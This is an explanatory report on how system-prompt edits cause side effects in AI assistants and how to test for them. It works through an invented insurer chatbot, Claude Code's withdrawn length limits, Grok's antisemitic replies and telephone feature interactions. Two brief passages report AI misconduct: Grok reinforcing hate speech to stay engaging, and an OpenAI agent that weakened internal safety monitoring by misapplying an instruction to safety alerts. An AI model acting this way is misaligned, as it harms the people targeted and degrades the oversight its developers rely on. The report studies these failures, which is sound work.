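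*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that repairs software before and after its developers renamed the command for submitting finished work and clarified when to use it. The agent solved 56.4% of 500 problems with the old prompt and 50.6% with the new one. If the prompts had been tested on separate sets of problems, the difference would fall just short of significance, with a p-value of about 0.07. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect.) Because both prompts were tested on the same problems, the drop of 29 solved problems is significant if fewer than about 220 problems changed between solved and unsolved. That seems likely, since a hard problem tends to stay hard, and even unrelated results would have produced only about 250 changes. So the edit probably made the agent worse at repairing software.

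### Reading forty results

The new rule works as intended in this invented test, raising the share of chat messages under 80 words from 31% to 96%. The table shows six of the 40 checks and uses the first run of each case to keep the arithmetic simple. Before the test, the owner of each domain decided how large a loss was acceptable. Nobody owned the exceptions, so the team had to find someone in the claims department to decide.

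| Behaviour | Cases | Old and new | Worse, better | 95% interval for the change, in points | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms identity | 600 | 97.0%, 96.0% | 15, 9 | −2.6 to +0.6 | 1 |
| Explains terms | 400 | 92.0%, 90.5% | 20, 14 | −4.4 to +1.4 | 5 |
| Includes appeals notice | 600 | 99.5%, 99.5% | 1, 1 | −0.5 to +0.5 | 1 |
| Offers an adviser | 300 | 95.0%, 90.0% | 21, 6 | −8.3 to −1.7 | 2 |
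| Looks up the claim | 500 | 98.6%, 98.4% | 4, 3 | −1.2 to +0.8 | 2 |
| Mentions exceptions | 200 | 94.0%, 70.0% | 50, 2 | −30.2 to −17.8 | 3 |

To test a single row, the team divides the difference between the "worse" and "better" counts by the square root of their sum. This is McNemar's test, and a result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For the exceptions it is 48/√52, or 6.7, which leaves no reasonable doubt. For the offer of an adviser it is 15/√27, or 2.9, with a p-value of about 0.004. (When only a handful of cases change, as with the appeals notice, both this test and the intervals in the table are rough, and the team should use an exact method.)

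But a p-value of 0.004 is weaker evidence when it comes from one of 40 checks. If the new rule had no effect on anything and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. On average, two of the 40 checks would give a false alarm. The insurer's checks aren't independent, because many of them score the same replies, but running 40 of them still makes a false alarm more likely than running one.

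The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of checks, 40, so each p-value has to be below 0.00125. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With either method, the fall in exceptions still counts as a real effect, but the fall in offers of an adviser does not.

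With the stricter threshold, the team would miss many more real effects. A check with an 80% chance of detecting a certain loss at the 0.05 level has only about a 34% chance at 0.00125. Restoring the 80% chance would take 2.1 times as many cases, or about 1,650 instead of 784 in the earlier example. That strictness makes sense for a researcher announcing a discovery, but for the insurer a false alarm means some extra testing, while a missed effect reaches distressed customers.

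The team could instead retest a behaviour on fresh cases whenever its result falls below 5%. A harmless rule would fail the same check twice only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of this happening anywhere in 40 independent checks is about 10%. If each round has an 80% chance of catching a real loss, both rounds would catch it 64% of the time, which is better than 34%, and the second round covers only a few behaviours. Suppose the team tries 300 new chats with distressed customers, and 19 get worse and five get better. The result is 14/√24, again about 2.9, so the team should accept that the word limit is crowding out the offer.

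### When a test finds no difference

The fall in identity checks from 97% to 96% isn't significant, but the rule could still be harmful, because the interval includes losses of up to 2.6 points. If the assistant should confirm identity in 50,000 chats a year, a loss that large would mean 1,300 more chats without the check. A team could make "no significant difference" more likely by running a smaller test, but the interval would be wider.

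A non-inferiority test supports a more useful claim, that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. The team chooses the margin before seeing the results, then checks whether even the worst value in the interval is within it. The explanation of insurance terms passes because the worst value in its interval is a loss of 4.4 points and its owner allowed five. The identity check fails because its interval extends beyond the one-point loss that the data protection office allowed. The rule may not have harmed the identity check, but 600 cases were too few to rule out a loss of more than one point.

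If the new rule really causes no loss, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

cases = 7.84 × share of cases that change / margin²

If 4% of cases change and the margin is one point, the test needs 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.01², or about 3,100 cases. A margin of two points would need a quarter as many. The data protection office should know this difference when it chooses a margin, though it may well decide that one point is worth the extra cases.

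For some behaviours, a change in either direction is a problem. If the assistant transfers too few customers, some won't get the help they need, and if it transfers too many, the advisers can't keep up. An equivalence test suits this case because it requires the whole interval to lie between two limits, such as a fall of three points and a rise of three points.

It makes more sense to set strict non-inferiority margins for the few behaviours where a small loss matters, and to use the others as alarms, than to require a non-inferiority result for all 40. If each check has an 80% chance of passing when the rule is harmless, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 40 pass is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. The insurer would therefore reject almost every harmless rule.

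### Mistakes by automated graders

Such a test produces tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so a program or a language model has to score most of them. A program can count words or look for the text of the appeals notice. Deciding whether a reply mentions the exception that matters to a particular customer takes judgement, and a language model will sometimes get it wrong.

Yang and colleagues report one of the better checks of automated grading. They had GPT-4.1 mini or a short program score each requirement, and a person reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6%. The standard deviation was eight percentage points, so the grader was probably much less reliable for some requirements than for others. If the reviewer saw each verdict before deciding, the true agreement may be lower.

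Even random grading mistakes make real effects harder to detect. Suppose the grader is wrong 4.4% of the time about good and bad replies alike. A true fall from 80% to 77% then appears as a fall from 77.4% to 74.6%, and the number of cases needed in an unpaired test rises from about 2,900 to about 3,800.

Grader mistakes are worse when they depend on the prompt. A grader might overlook an exception when the assistant squeezes it into half a sentence. Suppose the assistant mentions the exception in 94% of replies under both prompts, but one prompt produces long replies and the other short ones. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of the long replies that mention the exception and 8% of the short ones that do, the scores would be about 92% for the long replies and 86% for the short ones. Adding more cases would not remove this false difference, and it would make the team more confident in it.

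People can check the grader by scoring a random sample of replies from each prompt, without seeing the grader's verdict or knowing which prompt produced the reply. The team can then compare the grader's mistakes under the old and new prompts. A single agreement figure for both prompts combined could hide a difference between them.

The result also depends on how the grader scores cases where the behaviour doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues told their grader to record these as passes. If the insurer did the same, and exceptions mattered in one chat out of ten, the fall from 94% to 70% would appear as a fall from 99.4% to 97.0%, which most people would overlook. It is better to leave out the cases where the behaviour doesn't apply and report how many remain.

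### Groups of cases that get worse

An average can rise while some customers get worse answers. Muse and colleagues tested a second edit to the repair agent's prompt, which changed how the agent issues commands. The share of problems solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but when they divided the 500 problems into 60 groups ("slices"), 12 groups had more failures than before.

Rerunning every case after every edit is expensive, so CASPER is designed to predict which slices a change has harmed. From each log of the agent's steps, it calculates ten measures, such as the share of steps spent on testing, how often the tests failed and whether the agent kept editing the same file.

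A search program then tries many ways of dividing the problems into slices. It favours slices whose problems have similar measures and similar results under the old version, so in a typical slice the agent solved either all the problems or none. After a change, CASPER reruns only one to four problems from each slice. It compares the new results and logs with the old ones, estimates whether the agent got worse on each slice, and ranks the slices so developers can look at the most doubtful first.

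Muse and colleagues compared this ranking with a random order, using the area under a curve to score how quickly each reached the slices that had actually got worse. CASPER scored 27% to 49% higher than the random order for the two prompt edits and 8% to 46% higher for two changes of model. These gains may be overstated, because the random order scored between 0.40 and 0.45 when it should score about 0.5 if the curve covers the full range. CASPER's scores of 0.54 to 0.61 for the prompt edits would be a smaller improvement over 0.5.

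The definition of a harmed slice is also loose, because any increase in failures counts. The smallest slices have five problems, and a single unlucky run is enough to mark one as harmed. The search groups problems by their old result, so a slice in which the agent solved everything can only stay the same or get worse. Some of those slices would probably look worse even with no change to the prompt. A second run of the old version would have shown how many.

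CASPER has only been tried on software repair, and several of its measures make no sense elsewhere, such as the one that compares the files the agent edited with those in the known correct fix. An insurer would need its own measures, perhaps the number of claim lookups or the number of turns before a transfer, and would have to find out whether they predict bad replies. With only 40 checks and a few thousand chats, it can probably run everything.

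The team could still use slices without a search program, by grouping its cases by type of claim, the customer's mood and how far the conversation has gone. If the 50 replies that lost their exception are mostly about empty houses, the team learns where the losses are concentrated, which can't be seen from the overall fall from 94% to 70%. But 40 checks in ten groups make 400 comparisons, and some may look surprising by chance, so the team needs to retest any surprising group on fresh cases before acting on it.

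### Deciding and recording

Zhou recommends that organisations decide before testing which results will lead to which actions, such as blocking a release or requiring further review. Without such rules, it is easy to explain away a bad result. Zhou also suggests separating the people who make a change from those who judge it. At the insurer, the customer-experience team wants the word limit, so someone from another domain should sign off the results.

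The framework also calls for a frozen regression suite, a fixed set of important cases and past failures that the organisation reruns whenever the model, the prompt templates or the reference documents change. Each run checks for broken requirements rather than changes in wording. This is sensible, but nobody has yet tested the framework across several organisations, and it sets no metrics or thresholds, so each organisation must choose its own. Zhou also suggests that "minor prompt tweaks" might need only part of the suite. That is risky if it means running only the cases that look related to the change, since the repair agent's developers might well have considered renaming a command a minor tweak.

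The insurer can't release the word limit as it stands. Exceptions and the offer of an adviser now appear less often than the insurer's own limits allow, and the identity check remains unresolved. The team removes the old rule "Keep answers brief", which had made the loss of exceptions much worse, and rewrites the new one: "Keep chat messages to customers under 80 words, not counting legal notices, exceptions that affect the customer, or the offer of a human adviser."

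This is a different prompt, so the team has to run all 40 checks again, using fresh cases where it can because it chose the new wording to fix failures in the old ones. Suppose that exceptions now appear in 93% of the replies that need them and the offer of an adviser is back at 95%, with both intervals inside the allowed loss. The team also runs the identity check on 3,200 cases, of which 63 get worse and 61 get better. The interval is now −0.7 to +0.6 points, which the data protection office can accept.

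The record of the test should include what someone else would need to repeat it, including the full text of both prompts, the model version and settings, the cases, the number of runs, the margins and the grader's error rates under each prompt. It should report all 40 results, not just the significant ones, and the earlier version that failed. It should also list what the team did not test. In this case, every test chat was in English, no customer attached a photograph, and the longest conversation had ten turns.

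## Side effects found after release

Release exposes an assistant to situations its testers left out, such as photographs or 20-turn chats. It can also show that the tests were inadequate. In April 2026, Anthropic released a word limit that had passed weeks of testing, then withdrew it four days later.

### The length limits in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, says that the company's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. A few weeks before the model's release, staff began adjusting Claude Code to suit it. They reduced the wordiness partly through training and partly through the system prompt.

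The new rule was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to at most 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic tested the rule internally for several weeks, saw no decline in scores on the evaluations it had chosen, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

By then, Anthropic was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. As part of that work, it ran ablations on individual lines of the system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limits in its release of 20 April.

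*Steering Behavior Through Prompts*, an outside analysis of Claude Code's source code, describes the same rule at an earlier stage, when only Anthropic's employees had it. It quotes a code comment that puts the saving at about 1.2% of output tokens compared with "be concise" and gives the reason for the restriction as "to measure quality impact first". So Anthropic had suspected that the rule might lower quality, and had looked for a loss without finding one. The analysis recommends that readers put numerical limits in their own prompts but lists the effect on quality as unknown.

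### Two other faults at the same time

Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, and only one of them was a prompt rule.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted by mistake | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

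Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately. In its tests, lower effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company misjudged which of these its customers cared about more.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it took each step. When a user came back after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Because of a programming error, it kept clearing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.

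According to these dates, Anthropic had fixed both faults before it released the length limits. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), described the complaints on 14 April, two days before the limits went live, so the limits can't have caused the complaints that started the investigation. Anthropic credits users' feedback and reproducible examples with helping it find the problems, but it doesn't say how many people complained about the four days when the limits were in force. Without the other two faults, it might not have run the ablations that showed the limits were also at fault.

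Having several causes also slowed the diagnosis. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like general unreliability. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first it had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug that deleted reasoning harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause of that bug took more than a week.

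The insurer could have the same problem if it released its word limit in the same week as a new claims database. A customer who got a wrong answer would not know which change caused it, and the insurer might not either.

Outside measurements did little to separate the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Lower effort, lost reasoning or a limit on words between tool calls could each explain that shift. In Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), the head of the security firm TrustedSec puts the drop in code quality at 47%. His figure combines defects, security issues and completed tasks, so it isn't comparable with a 3% drop on one evaluation,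 and it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt rule.

### What the 3% drop leaves open

The case is good evidence that Anthropic's first set of evaluations was too narrow, since a broader set revealed a loss that the first had not. The first set may also have been too small. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% took 784 paired cases in the insurer's example, so "no regressions" may have meant only that any regressions were too small for the first set to detect.

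Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks were in the evaluation that showed the drop, how uncertain the 3% figure is, or how many other evaluations showed no drop. One bad result among many could be chance, as with the insurer's 40 checks. Finding the drop on two models makes chance less likely, although both presumably did the same tasks. Withdrawing the rule was still reasonable, because doing so had little downside and the rule's known benefit was small.

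The account is also ambiguous about what caused the loss. Its summary attributes the loss to the length limits "in combination with other prompt changes", but a later passage describes the limits as one addition with an outsized effect. Both could be true if the limits were harmful mainly in combination with another new line, much as the insurer's word limit was with "Keep answers brief". Anthropic doesn't name the other changes. The early tests might have found nothing because Anthropic made some of those changes after testing the limits, or because employees were using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one.

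Anthropic also doesn't explain how a length limit made the code worse. The text between tool calls may work as notes. A model that writes out why a test failed has the explanation in its context when it chooses the next step, and 25 words may be too few for that explanation. The remark that wordiness helped Opus 4.7 on hard problems fits this idea. But the model might also have focused too much on meeting the limit, as Qi and colleagues suggest happens with other constraints, or it might have taken the limit as a sign to do less work.

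The published result covers both limits together, so it can't show which one mattered. Removing each limit separately would be an easy first step. If the 25-word limit caused the harm, the notes explanation would become more likely. If the 100-word limit caused it, the exemption for tasks that need more detail failed to protect those tasks. The insurer's final rule relies on similar exemptions.

InfoQ offers weak support for Anthropic's diagnosis. It reports that a Reddit user found brevity instructions still in the prompt after the reversal and improved the results with a workaround. But the workaround was meant to counter five problems at once, including a failure to re-read source material, so it could have helped regardless of what the prompt said about length. The remaining instructions also may not have been the ones Anthropic withdrew.

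### Anthropic's new controls

Anthropic said it would now run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would continue testing the effect of individual lines, and it had built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. More of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

Anthropic also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that Claude reads, so that a change meant for one model would apply only to that model. The length limits were a response to Opus 4.7's wordiness, but Anthropic had also applied them to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic promised a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release. These precautions depend on someone recognising such a change beforehand, which is easy with a word limit but harder with something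 like a rule about date formats.

These controls seem sensible, though Anthropic has not claimed that they catch everything. In July 2026, Willison asked the Claude Code team whether they could be completely confident that an edit to the system prompt improved the output. Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence" (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). By then, a designated owner had to approve every change to the prompt, and different models had different prompts.

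Wu said the team was also building tests from users' complaints, such as Claude Code telling them to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. She acknowledged that these tests don't cover everything. They can stop a known annoyance from coming back, but only after someone has noticed it and complained.

That same month, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) described a much larger edit. Anthropic had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It could have said much the same about the length limits on 16 April. The July result is more convincing if the evaluations were broader by then, but it still covers only what they measure.

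Anthropic's staff also read transcripts of their own sessions and found conflicting instructions within single requests. For example, a request might include one instruction to add documentation "as appropriate" and another banning comments. Some of these conflicts involved the user's own request, so comparing the prompt's rules with one another could not have revealed them.

### Grok's instructions on tone

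Prompt text can also cause harm when nobody meant to add it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, late on 7 July, an update to another part of the code had added discarded instructions to the ones Grok was following. The discarded instructions remained active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot.

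xAI said it used "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible, and it blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

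The line about political correctness looks risky even on a quick reading, but the other two are ordinary style advice. If xAI is right, Grok matched the views in a post along with its tone. The insurer might see a milder version of this problem if it told its assistant to match each customer's tone. The assistant might then agree with an angry customer who called the claims department a gang of thieves.

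A screen of proposed rules would not have caught this, because nobody had proposed these rules. The insurer would have to check the text that reaches the model each time the surrounding software changes. xAI had already had trouble controlling its prompts in May 2025, when it blamed a reply about the Holocaust on an unauthorised modification and promised checks to stop anyone changing the prompt without review. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked which checks it had introduced. A review of edits to the prompt might well miss a change in the code that assembles it.

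These members of the US Congress also asked what tests xAI runs before an update and whether it had seen any warning signs. xAI's statement, as Engadget quotes it, covers neither point, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests missed the behaviour or xAI never tested the combined instructions.

They also couldn't check the diagnosis, and there were other possible explanations. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to a different line, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added that line the weekend before 8 July and removed it on 8 July, the day it disabled the chatbot, so the timing fits either explanation. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, an outside expert named Messing thought a change in the model's training was a more likely cause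 than a system prompt.

A careful ablation could largely settle this. If the hateful replies stopped when xAI removed the three lines and changed nothing else, the lines were at least part of the cause. Training could also have contributed, since a prompt can only draw on what a model has learnt. But the statement includes no test posts, replies or counts, and xAI says it has since reworked the entire system. The case strongly suggests that something in the update went badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence that these three lines were responsible.

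In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had read an instruction not to send messages too broadly and applied it to safety alerts, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Why published cases give no rate

These cases confirm that prompt rules can have side effects in real use, but they can't show how often. For that, someone would need to know how many rules organisations have added and how many of those had side effects. Published cases are what remains after several further steps:

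published cases = rules added × share with a side effect × share noticed × share traced to the rule × share published

Suppose there are three published cases. If people notice 10% of side effects, trace 20% of those to a rule and publish 5% of what they trace, the three cases represent about 3,000 side effects. If the shares are 50%, 50% and 20%, the same three cases represent 60. Nobody knows the real shares, and calculating a rate of side effects per rule would also require the number of rules added.

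Severe, sudden failures are much easier to notice than small declines. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues say that Grok publicly repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. A single user would hardly notice a 3% drop in coding performance. For example, an agent's failures might rise from 20 to 23 in every 100 tasks, but chance alone commonly changes the count by four over that many tasks.

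Research on AI incidents in general has found the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, says that reports favour acute and alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as dependency and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a single event to report. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the public AI Incident Database, and that such data usually reflects reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

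A rising number of reports is also hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that it can mean more harm per use, more use or more willingness to report. A single record can also cover one event or thousands. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

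They use such databases only to set a minimum, since the true amount of harm can't be lower than the amount on record. The Claude Code and Grok cases likewise show that side effects occur, provided the companies diagnosed them correctly, but they don't show how many there could be.

Companies also have a lot of control over what becomes public. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It published its detailed account only after weeks of complaints, some from customers who had cancelled their subscriptions. A company whose customers hadn't noticed a problem would have less reason to publish such an account. Nolan also reports speculation that Anthropic was really trying to save computing power. Anthropic rejects the suggestion that it wasn't open with its users, and outsiders have little way to settle the matter.

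The law rarely requires disclosure of AI incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents involving high-risk systems or general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and authorities don't have to publish those reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of developers and to extreme events such as catastrophic harm. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI as of May 2026. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares companies' financial filings with 1,901 AI incidents, likewise can't show whether an incident missing from a filing cost the company nothing or had a cost the company didn't disclose.

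The insurer's lost exceptions would probably never appear in any of these records. A customer who gets a short, friendly "yes" about a burst pipe has no reason to complain, and may learn of the exception only when the insurer declines the claim months later. Any complaint would then be about the claim, and the staff who handle it might never look at the chat.

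## Why screening cannot be exhaustive

To find every side effect before release instead of depending on complaints, the insurer would need a definition of a side effect, an unambiguous description of each rule, and a way to examine every conversation the assistant could have. Telephone engineers worked on a similar check in the 1990s, for systems that people had programmed line by line.

### Telephone features that clash

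A telephone feature is a function that a company adds to the basic service. Call waiting alerts a customer to a second call during the first, and forwarding on busy sends calls elsewhere when the line is in use. If a customer has both and a second call arrives, the network can announce the call or forward it, but either choice defeats one of the features. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) uses this example in its review of the field. Companies may design and test such features independently, as Turner and Magill (2013) point out in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*.

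Some clashes involve several people. Suppose a customer bars her phone from calling a certain number, then calls a friend whose busy line forwards to that number. Either the call goes through despite her bar, or her friend's forwarding fails. An engineer who tested each phone separately would miss this conflict.

Telephone features often interacted. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) looked at eight common features and found documented interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Some pairs had more than one, so there were 37 interactions in all.

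In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) collected examples of feature interactions and sorted them by cause, so that researchers could see how much of the problem a proposed method covered. Au and Atlee tried their own method on this benchmark in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (1997). They described each feature as a set of states, such as "ringing" and "connected", with the events that lead from one to another. A program then combined the features and looked for interference in every state the combination could reach. They could describe 15 of the 19 features in this way, and the program detected 11 of the 23 interactions. They hoped it would eventually detect 15. All 23 interactions were already known, so the result doesn't show how many unknown ones the program would find.

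Au and Atlee say that two features interact if one behaves differently when the other is present. They add that many interactions are intentional, since features are meant to change the service. The word limit, likewise, is supposed to change almost every reply. A complete check would therefore have to distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes that distinction as often subjective. In one of its examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and her secretary, Bob, is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice has borrowed his office, Alice's calls should stop at Bob's phone. Software that handled both cases the same way would be wrong in one of them.

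### Conflicts in a written model

Formal tools remove some of this vagueness by making people write exactly what they mean. One example is a language for writing SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", and the author can add exceptions with "unless" and deadlines with "within".

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives the example of a system that detects falls. One rule requires the system to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall. Another forbids the call during those two minutes if the emergency level is below L2. Software translates the rules into a mathematical notation for sequences of events. A model checker, a program that explores the sequences this notation allows, then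 finds one in which the rules conflict: a fall at level E1, followed by the passing of time.

The checker's output is hard to read. In a small study, experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules. They fixed two of the four problems on their own and all four when a language model explained the output.

If the written model is finite and the checker explores all of it, it will find every conflict of the type it checks for, including ones nobody suspected. But Calder and colleagues report that few tools for telephone features could do this, because the number of states grew so quickly that many tools examined only selected behaviour. *Formal Criteria for Feature Interactions in Telecommunications Systems* (Bredereke, 1996) instead offers criteria that flag every spot that might be critical, and people then have to work out which ones are real problems.

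Any such guarantee covers only what someone has written down. Suppose the insurer translates two of its rules like this:

- when ClaimDeclined then SendAppealsNotice
- when SendReply then not ExceedWordLimit

A checker would find no conflict, because neither line includes the notice's length, 110 words. Someone would have to add it, and anyone who thinks to add it has probably already noticed the conflict. The checker would be more useful if the insurer recorded the length of every required text. If it could handle arithmetic, it could then find sets of three or four texts that together exceed the limit.

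Many prompt rules can't be translated this way. Zave points out that nobody can define an inconsistency precisely without knowing the language that describes the features and the operation that combines them. The insurer's rules are in ordinary English, and nobody has specified how the model combines them. *Arbiter* has a similar limit, since it is exhaustive only within its five rules and the labels that Mason assigned by hand.

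Even a perfect translation would prove only that some reply could obey all the rules, not that the assistant will write it. The short answer about the burst pipe obeyed all the rules, and a longer one that mentioned the exception would have too. As Calder and colleagues say, formal results are about the model and have value only if someone can relate them to the working system.

They also mention the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what a new feature leaves unchanged. To prove that the word limit has no side effects, the insurer would have to list everything about the replies that should stay the same.

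### When the number of combinations matters

The new rule could interfere with any one of the 40 old rules, any of 780 pairs or any of 9,880 sets of three. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sets of all sizes. For a fixed prompt, that number is only weak evidence that the rule can't be tested properly.

Every customer gets the same 41 rules, so the team has one new prompt to compare with one old prompt. Each test conversation uses all 41 rules. The team doesn't need to test a prompt with only rules 3, 17 and 41, because no customer will use it. Telephone companies had a harder problem because customers chose their own features, and eight optional features make 256 combinations.

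The number of combinations does matter when rules depend on circumstances. Suppose 12 of the insurer's rules each apply in a different situation, such as when the assistant declines a claim or a customer is distressed. Those 12 situations can combine in 4,096 ways. Some combinations are impossible and many are rare, but one that required three separate texts came up when the distressed customer asked which documents to send.

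The number of combinations also matters when software assembles the prompt from modules that users choose. Lin and Liu give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 10,000 add-on "skills" written by its community. These make about 50 million pairs, so testing them all at one per second would take more than a year and a half. Lin and Liu suggest testing a random sample of pairs, concentrating on pairs that look risky, or using a covering design. A user with 20 skills has only one combination to test, but someone who publishes a new skill can't know which other skills users will combine it with.

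Finally, the number of old rules involved can matter when the team looks for the cause of a failure. If the new rule interferes with a single old one, the team can remove half of the old rules, see whether the failure persists, and keep halving the group that contains the interfering rule. Six rounds are enough to find one rule among 40. But if the failure requires two old rules along with the new one, the two may end up in different halves. The failure would then disappear whichever half the team removed, and the team would have to try other groupings. This makes the failure harder to repair, but no harder to detect in the full prompt.

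### More conversations than anyone can test

A fixed prompt must still work with whatever customers write. Models typically choose from a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, so there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be about 10³⁰¹ sensible texts. A computer running a billion tests a second for a billion years could test fewer than 10²⁶ of them.

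Ordinary software has the same problem. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 10³⁸ possible inputs, but testers can still test it by grouping together inputs that the code treats alike. If a program automatically approves claims up to £500, they might try £499, £500 and £501, and they can read the code to confirm that it has no special rule for an amount such as £312.

The insurer can't read a language model's weights in this way to find out which messages it treats alike, and the model may treat messages with the same meaning differently. Lin and Liu cite earlier research in which changes to a prompt's formatting that kept its meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That result is extreme and may not apply to current models. Still, a tester who has tried "Does my policy cover a burst pipe?" can't be certain how the model will handle "pipe burst, water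 everywhere, am I covered??"

The reply also depends on more than the customer's words, including the claim record, earlier messages and any attached photographs, and the assistant may answer the same question differently the next time. Testers can use a random sample of chats to estimate how often a failure occurs in similar chats, but not to show that it never occurs.

### Effects that nobody measured

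If the insurer could run every possible conversation under both prompts, almost all the replies would differ, because the new rule is meant to shorten them. Someone would still have to decide which differences matter. The team's 40 checks are one attempt at this, but a model could pass all 40 and still have changed in a way nobody thought to check.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) similarly argue that even perfect enforcement of a policy by guardrails, the filters that block forbidden output, doesn't show that the policy was right. They add that blocking more output can be harmful, since a filter may withhold a warning that someone needs. A word limit can also cause a model to leave out a needed warning.

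Some effects don't appear in any single reply. Customers who get shorter answers may ask three questions instead of one, or give up on the chat and phone instead. Some may decide not to appeal because a bare refusal sounds final, even with the full notice below it. The insurer would have to look at call volumes, the number of appeals and what happened to claims months later to notice these changes.

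Many developers may test far less than this. Lin and Liu surveyed four open-source agents that build their prompts from separate modules. One project relied on manual tests of behaviour. The other three had automated tests that covered things like file structure or whether templates produced text. None of the four had regression tests to check whether changing one module altered the behaviour of another.

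### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the model, tools and customers at the time of testing. Rerunning the tests after each new model or prompt edit helps, but the tools and customers can change even when the model and prompt stay the same. Engineers might change the claims database to return a 2,000-word history instead of one line. Customers might learn that answers are short and start sending five questions at once.

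Because new telephone services kept arriving, engineers also developed ways to detect clashes during a call. In one method that Calder and colleagues describe, a program called a feature manager monitors the messages in the network. If two features try to handle the same event, the manager treats this as a clash and gives one of them priority. It doesn't need a description of every feature in advance, so it can work with features created later.

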